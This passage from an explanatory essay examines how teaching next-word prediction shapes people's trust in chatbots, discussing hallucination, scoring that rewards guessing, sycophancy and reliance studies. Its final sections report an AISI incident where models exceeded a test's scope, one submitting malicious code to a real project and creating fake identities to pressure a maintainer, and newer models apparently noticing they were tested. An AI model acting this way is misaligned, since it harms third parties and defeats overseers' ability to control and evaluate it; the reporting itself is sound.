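The effect of an answer's likelihood was more persistent. On the ciphers, o1's accuracy was 92% for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap of 45 percentage points is no smaller than GPT-4's 38-point gap. o1 also tended to write more reasoning before it reached an unlikely answer. The difference between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in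 a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

These numbers are two years old and are weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families for a related weakness. One question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk such short distances, but the car has to be at the car wash. On 500 everyday questions with a tempting wrong answer, the Gemini model was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

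In another test, the models had to choose which of two similar scientists matched a description. Only one fact in the description distinguished them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. Many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when the researchers asked about that fact separately.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that are frequent in pretraining text, as the next-word explanation would suggest. But they designed the questions to cause such errors, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. They also took the misleading associations in the everyday questions from a database of word associations and didn't count how often those associations occur in training text. McCoy and colleagues' evidence about frequency is stronger because they counted how often many of their tasks appear in large collections of web text.

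*Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) found that how hard a problem is for a language model depends on its logical form as well as the probability of its text.

Next-word prediction gives chatbot users a good reason to take particular care when the right answer differs slightly from something familiar, as with an unusually spelled surname, a deliberately altered famous quotation, or an old riddle with one fact changed. This is more specific than the advice to check everything.

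### Why error-free text can still lead to false answers

Hallucination is the mistake that courses most want to explain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces it partly to pretraining and partly to the way developers test models. An updated version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

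Their argument about pretraining begins with training text that contains no errors. Suppose it includes 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are about somebody whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how often the next item will be new. Here it implies that about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will belong to people whose birthdays weren't in the text.

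A model can't work out a birthday that is missing from its training data, because birthdays follow no pattern. The best it can do is guess, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. It could say "I don't know", but pretraining rewards it for matching the text, which usually states a date. The share of birthdays that appear only once in the training data gives an estimate of the share that are missing, though a model may remember many of those it saw once. If 20% appear only once, a base model should give false answers to at least about 20% of questions about birthdays.

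The full theorem subtracts corrections that are small only if there is a lot of text. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate in this example is about 18%. With one million birthday statements instead of 100 million, it would be about 8%. For facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of most countries, the minimum is zero, and models rarely get those wrong.

Kalai and colleagues derive this from a more general result, that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any language model can act as a classifier if software labels a statement "valid" when the model gives it more than a certain probability, and "error" otherwise. They test this classifier on a mixture that is half true statements from the training source and half random errors, and prove that:

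share of the model's own statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of the mixture it labels wrongly − corrections

In the birthday example, 20% of the true statements concern people missing from the text, so the classifier can't recognise them. These statements make up 10% of the whole mixture, and doubling that gives 20%.

This supports the classroom explanation of how chatbots are trained, but not of how they produce output. Kalai and colleagues point out that their proof applies to any model trained to match the distribution of text, not only to next-word predictors. They consider a model's writing one word at a time no more significant than a person's speaking one word at a time. A diffusion model that revised whole paragraphs at once would have the same trouble with birthdays missing from its training data.

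The proof also doesn't mean that chatbots must hallucinate. A program could answer questions using a database and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never invent anything. It would be a poor model of internet text, but a chatbot doesn't need to be a good one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for the general public, lists the belief that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception.

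### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The average score for a guess is:

average score = chance of being right − penalty × chance of being wrong

If wrong answers aren't penalized, a guess that has a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is better than the zero for "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess scores 0.1 − 3 × 0.9 = −2.6 on average.

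| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guess with a 10% chance | Guess with a 60% chance | Guess with an 80% chance | Guessing pays if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −8.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the other gives only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models, training data and algorithms, so each of these choices favors models that guess. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

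The *Nature* version adds an experiment with four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and gave a final answer only if it judged the two answers consistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. If the scoring took off one point for each wrong answer, the change would raise the score from 0.43 to 0.52.

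Kalai and colleagues therefore want test questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, as some school exams do. Telling GPT-5 that a wrong answer would lose as many points as a right one gained raised its score under that rule from 0.05 to 0.18, without further training. All four models were still overconfident. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, they would have scored higher by never answering.

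Next-word prediction can't explain this part of the problem, because people choose the scoring rules. Someone who has heard only that chatbots predict words would have no reason to think that different scoring rules could make them more honest, and would be surprised by how much leading models now differ in how often they guess.

### How well the theory fits

The theory fits the best-known kind of hallucination, invented books and articles, badly. Authors, publishers and libraries list most publications in several places, so few should appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this. It doesn't contradict their proof, which gives only a minimum error rate, but they have to add another cause, that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

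Hu and colleagues' models had often learned the decisive fact about a scientist but still chose the wrong name. Missing facts can't explain those errors, although a tendency to favour familiar associations might.

Another objection, raised in *Innovation* (2026), is that the earlier theory in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* defines truth only by the source of the training text. If that source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination. The 2025 version largely avoids this by dividing statements into valid and false ones at the start. But it still treats a long biography with one wrong date as just as large an error as one that is entirely invented.

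The argument about scoring is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting one remedy. It doesn't compare models trained under different scoring rules, so it can't show how much today's tests add to hallucination. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper, and a company that trains its own models can penalise wrong answers without waiting for public tests to change. *Beyond Binary Rewards* shows that changing the reward in training can improve calibration.

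### Bad data and missing data

The Department for Education blames hallucinations partly on flawed or incomplete training data. Models do repeat errors and conspiracy theories from their training text, although post-training removes some of these. But Kalai and Vempala describe a cause that doesn't depend on data quality, and the birthday example assumes the training text has no errors. A course that teaches that bad data is the only cause is therefore wrong.

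Missing data is a better explanation, since the invented birthdays belong to people whose birthdays aren't in the training text, but it is incomplete because a chatbot could still answer "I don't know." It invents a date because pretraining rewarded it for writing like text that gives dates, and because later training and testing didn't reward it enough for answering "I don't know." Developers also can't fill every gap in the data, since some birthdays aren't written down anywhere.

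The difference matters when schools choose tools. The department recommends Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy that draws on the national curriculum, and tells teachers that such tools reduce the time they spend reviewing material. Giving a model reliable documents does reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to guess can still do so when a search doesn't find the answer. A teacher who thinks bad data is the only cause of hallucination may stop checking answers that the documents don't cover, even though the department advises checking every output.

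### Miscounted letters and flattery

Some common mistakes have little to do with which words are likely. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. The model receives the word as four tokens, "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". A learner who has heard about tokens might expect this mistake, but not one who has heard only that chatbots work with words. Tokens don't hide spelling completely, since GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of the 1,000 single-token words that McCoy and colleagues gave it. Models seem to have difficulty using the spelling without writing it out. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, listed the letters one by one and counted correctly.

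Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, is a more serious omission. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared how eleven leading models and people responded to similar accounts of personal behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody.

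Text prediction may account for some of chatbots' flattery. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large base models also tended to repeat a user's stated views. One possible reason is that people who talk to each other online often agree, so agreement is a likely continuation. But post-training can make a chatbot much more flattering, even though it still writes one token at a time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and that its changes had weakened the reward that had limited flattery.

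## Does the explanation make people trust chatbots too much or too little?

A learner who knows what mistakes to expect from a chatbot still has to decide whether to accept a particular answer. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. A lesson that makes people doubt every answer equally will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. A lesson helps only if people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

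Few experiments have taught people about next-word prediction and then measured what they do with a chatbot's answers. The two described below don't show a clear improvement. In the larger one, the explanation hardly changed how often people agreed with the chatbot. In the smaller one, students who read it along with a list of ChatGPT's faults rejected more correct answers. Lessons built around practice or specific advice have had more encouraging results.

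### What people believe without a lesson

In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, polled people in the United States on what ChatGPT does when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) gives these figures:

| What people think the chatbot is doing | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
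| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human writes in the background | 6% |

The next-word explanation should be compared with these beliefs as well as with a complete account of how chatbots work. Someone who thinks a chatbot copies its answers from a database may take an exact date or page number as a sign that the answer is reliable. Next-word prediction explains how a chatbot can produce an exact date that appears in no source. The explanation leaves out post-training, but it is much closer to the truth than the belief that a chatbot is a database, a script or a hidden typist. The database belief is partly right about chatbots that search the web.

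Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct the mistake. Among regular users, 44% chose the database and only 27% chose word prediction. The poll doesn't show whether people who chose the database trust chatbots more, or whether they would trust them less after learning the truth, and finding out would take an experiment.

Experiments show that people without special instruction often accept wrong answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 experiment that used Step 3.5 Flash, a model the researchers chose because it was usually wrong on their questions. People working without AI got 27% of the questions right and admitted 44% of the time that they didn't know. With the model's help, those figures fell to 9% and 3%. Paying people for good answers raised them only to 16% and 8%. Because the model was chosen for its mistakes,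 the experiment can't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary life, but it does show that some people give up a correct answer of their own for a wrong one from a machine.

The way chatbots present their answers contributes to over-reliance. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, who compared models' confidence in their answers with users' confidence in them. Users overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to reflect how sure the model was, users' confidence became more realistic. Developers could therefore reduce over-reliance by changing how explanations are worded, without teaching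 users how the model works.

### A five-minute video about next-word prediction

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the classroom explanation most directly, in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They made three videos, each under five minutes long, with the same narrator and introduction and similar graphics. One presented language models as machines, one as tools and one as companions.

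The machine video explained next-word prediction, including pretraining and how a model generates text one word at a time. Its example was "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", which a model might continue with "beach", "waterpark" or "mountains". The tool video described uses for language models and gave tips on asking for what you want. The companion video described language models as social partners.

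The machine video did not mention post-training or warn viewers about false answers. It also made none of the stronger claims found in some courses, such as that a model understands nothing or has no sense of truth, and it even called the first stage of prediction "context understanding". The experiment therefore tests how explaining the mechanism affects people when nobody tells them what to conclude from it.

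In the first study, in November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. People who watched the machine video did not give lower ratings than people who watched no video.

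Ratings of emotional and bodily capacities had little room to fall. They averaged 1.75 and 1.12 across all the groups, so most people already thought that a language model can't feel sad or tired. Ratings of cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and knowing things, averaged 4.60 and had plenty of room to fall, but the machine video didn't lower them either. Learning that a chatbot predicts words evidently doesn't lead people to conclude on their own that it can't think.

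The video did change how people felt about language models. Viewers of the machine video rated their overall feelings at 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.48 for people who saw no video. They were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 compared with 4.70). Their trust in what models write fell between the tool group's, which was highest at 4.77, and the companion group's, which was lowest at 4.31.

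This is discouraging for educators who hope that explaining the mechanism will make chatbots less appealing. However, the tool video raised people's confidence in using models at least as much, so the explanation of next-word prediction may have had little to do with the increase. Any of the videos also made people surer of their ratings of models' mental capacities. A short, friendly video about almost any aspect of chatbots might make an unfamiliar technology seem more manageable.

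### What the video did to people's answers

Chen and colleagues measured reliance in a second study in August 2025, with 604 people who used chatbots no more than about twice a week. Participants who were assigned a video watched it first, and then everyone answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictional chatbot called Theta. Each question had two possible answers and covered a topic few people know about, such as whether the human brain has shrunk over the past 100,000 years.

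The researchers prepared Theta's replies in advance, each about 100 words long. Half gave the right answer and half the wrong one, and half of each kind also contradicted themselves. For example, one reply correctly said that scuba divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then claimed that the government had completely banned diving there.

People chose the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whether or not they had watched a video and whichever one it was. The average was 74.4% in the tool group, 75.1% in the machine group, 75.8% in the group without a video and 76.6% in the companion group. None of these differences was statistically significant, so this measure gives no evidence that the next-word explanation made people rely on Theta more or less.

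The machine video did make a difference when Theta contradicted itself. Agreement across all groups was 85% for consistent replies and 62% for contradictory ones, but the gap was wider in the machine group, at 87% and 57%. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may help people stay alert to unreliable answers.

The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the video did cause this effect, but that doesn't prove it improved their judgement, because half of the contradictory replies gave the right answer. Someone who receives four contradictory replies, two right and two wrong, will end up with two correct answers whether they accept all four or reject all four. Noticing the contradictions helps only if the person can also work out which half of the reply to believe.

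Participants got 45% of the questions right whether or not Theta was consistent, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. They agreed with Theta somewhat more often when it was wrong than when it was right, perhaps because the questions had surprising answers, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. Under these conditions, there was no reason to expect that becoming more suspicious of contradictions would raise anyone's score.

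It might in ordinary use, if chatbots contradict themselves more often when they are wrong. Real chatbots also give far fewer wrong answers to simple factual questions than Theta did. When 95% of answers are right, a person who becomes generally suspicious has many more right answers to reject than wrong ones. The study measured only what people did straight after the video, on questions that had no consequences for them and that they couldn't discuss with the chatbot. A learner who remembers next-word prediction a month later, while asking about a medicine, might behave quite differently.

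### When warnings come with the explanation

Courses almost always add warnings when they teach next-word prediction. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a text much closer to an ordinary lesson and measured under-reliance as well as over-reliance. The participants were 36 Estonian students in their last year of secondary school.

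Everyone read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. A randomly chosen group of 19 also read that ChatGPT predicts the next word, with the example "The dog is ___". The text told them that ChatGPT "does not think or experience the world like humans do" and is essentially an extremely large statistical model. It then gave advice on writing prompts, showed screenshots of ChatGPT's mistakes, warned that it sounds confident even when wrong, and recommended checking facts. The extra material took three to four minutes to read.

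The students then tried eight mathematical puzzles. For each one, they saw a recommendation from GPT-4o and decided whether to use it. Four of the recommendations were right and four were wrong. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

| | Introduction only | Introduction and lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that students accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Correct recommendations that students rejected | 19% | 37% |
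| Recommendations that students judged correctly | 63% | 57% |

Only the increase in rejected correct recommendations was statistically significant. The students who read the lesson reported learning more about how ChatGPT works than the other group did, so they apparently understood the explanation, but it didn't help them spot mistakes in the puzzles.

Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson simply made students dislike ChatGPT, because that should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance did fall by 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way because there were so few students. The results are therefore compatible with a general loss of trust that affected right and wrong recommendations about equally.

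The experiment has other weaknesses. The researchers left out five students who had read the longer text in less than 30 seconds, which may have left unusually careful readers in that group. The lesson also combined the next-word explanation with warnings and advice, so it is unclear which part made students reject correct answers. Chen and colleagues' machine video explained the mechanism without warnings, and overall agreement stayed the same. This weakly suggests that the warnings are the more likely cause, but the two experiments differ in many other ways.

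Research on other kinds of AI advice also suggests that encouraging distrust can backfire. In experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, people classified images with the help of an AI system that became less reliable over time. Calls for scepticism tended to make their performance worse, according to TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found something similar when it tested several ways of changing how people use a language model's advice. Palod and colleagues report that these reduced over-reliance but did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the model.

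Short texts sometimes work. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Earlier experiments of this kind used simulated AI systems, though, and people may respond differently to a chatbot that gives fluent reasons for its answers.

People also under-rely on chatbots when they haven't had a lesson. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed students' conversations with ChatGPT as they worked on quiz problems. In 14.6% of attempts, students ignored a correct suggestion and then got the answer wrong, while in 4.1% they followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer. The paper concludes that the students did not over-rely on AI. That is too generous, because the percentages depend on how often ChatGPT was right. If it was right nine times out of ten, students had nine times as many chances to ignore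 good advice as to follow bad advice, so they could have followed every bad suggestion and still have ignored a larger number of good ones.

### Practice and specific advice

A more successful lesson taught students what to do while using a chatbot. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for students aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The first part explained how language models generate text, why they make mistakes and why a fluent answer isn't necessarily a good one. The paper doesn't specify whether this included next-word prediction. In the second part, students discussed faulty answers and worked in small groups on prompts. They predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and improved the prompt if necessary.

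Two days later, 76 students from the workshop and 40 who hadn't attended each worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Every problem came with a suggested prompt. The students didn't know that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 79% | 74% |
| Accepted a prompt with missing information | 67% | 52% |
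| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a prompt with missing information | 28% | 59% |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop students' opinions of the chatbot's replies also depended more on how good the prompt was, which suggests that they noticed more of the poor replies. The clearest change was in follow-up questions, which let students put off deciding whether to trust the chatbot and so avoid some of the trade-off between relying on it too much and too little.

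It is less clear that the workshop made students better at recognising bad prompts. They accepted fewer good prompts as well as fewer bad ones, and the 15-point difference for bad prompts was not reliably larger than the 5-point difference for good ones. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the students may have become more willing to act on doubts they would have had anyway. Among students who did not take the workshop, those who replaced a good prompt with their own tended to get worse results, so rejecting the suggestion could do harm. This pattern did not appear among workshop students.

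This is weaker evidence that the workshop caused these differences than a randomised experiment would provide, because the school assigned whole classes by timetable and the groups may have differed in ability from the start. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were weaker students, their absence made the workshop look more effective. Scores improved only slightly, and nobody knows whether the improvement lasted longer than two days.

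A randomised trial in Australia found a more selective effect. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) studied 592 adults who had used ChatGPT and did not have a university education. One group watched an animation of less than four minutes about using ChatGPT for health, another looked at images with the same content, and a third saw a poster on healthy eating.

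Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT certain questions, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"). Some questions asked for general knowledge, such as what gout is, and others asked for personal advice, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for it. The animation lowered the average for the riskier questions from 3.12 to 2.42, and the images lowered it to 2.69. The averages for the safer questions were almost the same in all three groups, between 3.89 and 3.94.

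The lesson also lowered people's general trust in ChatGPT, from 3.17 to 2.58 out of 5 in the animation group, yet they remained just as willing to ask it what gout is. A lesson can lower trust without discouraging every use if it tells people which uses to be careful with. However, Ayre and colleagues measured what people intended to ask, not what they went on to ask. The materials also advised people on which kinds of question to avoid, and participants may mostly have remembered that advice. Such advice goes out of date, since a question that was risky to ask a chatbot in 2024 may be less risky to ask a better one.

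Specific advice goes out of date as chatbots change, so somebody has to keep track of what they do well. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends that AI literacy programmes give people simple summaries of how models perform, because a benchmark score of 85% means little to most users. The next-word explanation goes out of date more slowly, but it helps people much less in choosing which answers to check.

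Changing what the chatbot shows people may work at least as well as a lesson. Palod and colleagues gave 125 people difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI system's answers, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted about 61% of the right ones and 53% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw arguments for and against each answer accepted about 68% of the right ones and 47% of the wrong ones. Those who saw only arguments in favour accepted more of both, 75% of the right ones and about 58% of the wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so these differences are uncertain. Still, showing arguments on both sides raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, while the Estonian lesson did not do both.

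### Do people who know more about AI rely on it more wisely?

Much of the evidence on this question comes from comparing people who already know a lot about AI with people who don't. These comparisons can't show how a lesson would affect trust, because the two groups also differ in education, age, occupation and how often they use AI.

In the best-known study, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who knew less about AI were typically more open to using it. They attribute this to a sense of magic, since people who don't know how AI works are more likely to feel awe when it does something that seems to require human qualities.

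In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the people who watched the machine video liked language models more. This doesn't support the idea that explaining next-word prediction makes chatbots seem less magical and people more cautious. One short video may change people less than years of learning, and people can be open to using AI without believing its mistakes. But when a randomised experiment and a comparison of existing groups give different results, the experiment is better evidence of a lesson's effect.

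Other comparisons suggest that knowing more about AI can bring overconfidence. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had people use ChatGPT to solve logic problems from an American law school entrance test and then estimate how many they had got right. On average, people overestimated their scores, and Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that those who knew more about AI did so by more than novices. Perhaps technical knowledge makes people feel that they are supervising the chatbot when they are only copying from it. Confident people may also be more inclined to learn about AI, and this kind of study can't separate the two explanations.

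Some results suggest that people who know more about machine learning are less likely to trust AI too much. Puppart and Aru cite a study of doctors choosing antidepressants. Those who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar" with it. Experience with statistics or with patients might explain part of that gap.

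People's reports about themselves may also be a poor guide to their behaviour. Among Clerc and colleagues' students, neither attitudes to AI nor general awareness of their own thinking predicted how they used the chatbot or how well they did. The correlation between their answers on the AI questionnaire and their scores was almost zero (0.01). Teachers who ask learners whether they feel more critical after a lesson therefore find out very little about whether those learners will accept a chatbot's next wrong answer.

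### Does human-like wording do harm?

Jane Waite claims in the government training for school staff that human-like descriptions of AI mislead students. She is claiming both that the wording changes what people believe and that the changed beliefs do harm.

Chen and colleagues' companion video supports the first part. People who watched it rated language models' cognitive capacities at an average of 5.00 out of 7, compared with 4.47 in the other groups, and their emotional capacities at 2.15, compared with 1.62. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so people were drawing their own conclusions. The researchers found the same effect in a new group nine months later.

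The companion video went much further than a teacher's choice of verb. It showed the model as a robot character and spent a whole section presenting it as a social partner, while the other videos showed a box labelled "LLM". The result therefore doesn't show that the sentence "the model learns from text" would mislead pupils. The participants were also adults, whereas the Raspberry Pi Foundation's advice is mainly about children.

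Higher ratings aren't always mistakes. The list of cognitive capacities included "doing computations" and "remembering things", and people are right to rate a language model highly on computation. The rise in emotional ratings is better evidence that viewers' understanding got worse, though an average of 2.15 out of 7 means that most viewers still doubted that models have feelings.

These experiments give less support to the second part of the claim. In the first study, the companion group trusted models' outputs less than any other group did. In the second, it agreed with Theta no more often than the others did. In a separate randomised survey of 954 people, published in 2024, Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and colleagues compared human-like and plain descriptions of two fictional AI products. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products when the descriptions were human-like, although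 the result varied with the product and the kind of wording.

In Chen and colleagues' second study, the companion video raised people's ratings of models' cognitive capacities but did not change reliance. Yet people who rated those capacities one point higher had about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta. That correlation alone would have suggested that human-like descriptions increase reliance by raising the ratings. The two results may differ because people who are generally impressed by chatbots both rate them highly and accept their answers, or because the video's effect on the ratings was too small to change what people did.

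Using a chatbot weakened some of the video's influence. Half of the participants rated the model's capacities before working with Theta, and the other half did so afterward, having seen eight answers full of mistakes and contradictions. In the companion group, people who rated the model afterward gave lower ratings for cognitive capacities (5.41 compared with 5.83), but their ratings for emotional capacities weren't reliably different.

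The relationships with chatbots that worry Waite most would probably take weeks or months of conversation to form. They could also form without affecting how students answer factual questions, so a quiz with eight trivia questions can't test for them.

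## Does the explanation make people misjudge what AI systems can do and the harm they can cause?

Someone who carefully checks every answer from a chatbot can still badly misjudge what AI systems do when companies give them tools and let them work unsupervised. The next-word explanation might seem to justify expecting little from such systems. This bad inference does little harm if hardly anyone draws it, so judging the harm requires separate evidence about whether people who learn the explanation actually expect less.

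### Do learners conclude that AI is weak or harmless?

The experiments on teaching next-word prediction give only indirect evidence on this question. Chen and colleagues' machine video didn't lower people's ratings of models' cognitive capacities, but those ratings don't reliably show what tasks people think a model can complete. A viewer might rate a model's reasoning at 5 out of 7 and still be astonished that it can repair a large program without help. After their lesson, Puppart and Aru's students rejected more of ChatGPT's correct answers to puzzles, but the puzzles gave them no reason to think about AI agents or danger.

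Researchers could test the explanation's effect directly by randomly assigning people to a lesson on next-word prediction, a lesson that also covers post-training and tools, or no lesson. They would then ask people to estimate things that can be checked, such as whether a current system can complete a particular programming job, and to report how much they worry about specific harms. Checking the estimates matters because a lesson that lowers everyone's estimates would help people who expect too much but mislead people who already expect too little.

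A poll is weak evidence of whether the explanation makes people misjudge AI. If the people who chose word prediction in the Searchlight Institute's survey turned out to be less worried about AI, the reason could be their age, education or job rather than the explanation.

Some courses go beyond the next-word explanation and tell learners what language models can't do. Bergstrom and West, for example, warn against thinking that the models can reason logically. A learner who accepts that warning in late 2026 underestimates what the best models can do in mathematics, whatever effect the next-word explanation has on its own.

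### When the text is a command

The explanation usually comes with advice to check what the chatbot writes, which assumes that a person reads the text before anything happens. An agent's text is often a command to edit a file or send a message, which other software carries out immediately. The next-word explanation describes an agent's output as accurately as a chatbot's, but the message may already have been sent by the time a person checks the command.

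The explanation also gives no idea of how much an agent can get done this way. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this with a time horizon. It finds out how long skilled people take to complete each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve, which can be written as:

chance of success = σ(b × log₂(time horizon ÷ time a person needs))

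If a task takes a person as long as the agent's time horizon, the logarithm is 0 and σ gives 0.5, so the horizon is the length of task that the agent completes half the time. The number b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 27 hours and an invented b of 0.6, an agent has about an 81% chance of completing a task that takes a person 5 hours, and a 23% chance of completing one that takes 108 hours.

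Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

People easily misread these numbers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people in the comparison also had little background for each task, like a new employee or a freelancer. And success "half the time" can mean very different results from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours,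 it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The exact horizons are uncertain, partly because METR has to estimate how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Even 12 hours of skilled programming is far more than people would expect from the comparison with a phone's autocomplete.

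### A test that reached a real project

Things can go wrong when a model acts, as happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of models' hacking skills. AISI had given the models access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to find out what they could do.

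*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that staff at a UK institute reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The institute found that no harm resulted.

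In October AISI published a closer study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which its researchers replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Researchers using probes have found a similar pattern with factual truth, where a model can carry information that doesn't control what it writes. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave when they didn't think so.

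The incident shows that a system that writes one token at a time can try to do harm without anyone asking it to or believing anything it has written. AISI drew a similar lesson in a statement summarised in MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). It said it now has to consider agents that "take unintended action beyond their authorized scope", as well as deliberate misuse by people. But one incident under unusually permissive conditions can't show how often agents do such things in ordinary use.

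Next-word prediction doesn't rule this out. The internet contains plenty of malicious code and stories about hackers who deceive people, so even a base model might write similar commands if somebody connected it to the same tools. Even if post-training didn't exist, it would be a mistake to assume that a system that only produces text can only mislead readers.

### Why training on reward matters for risk

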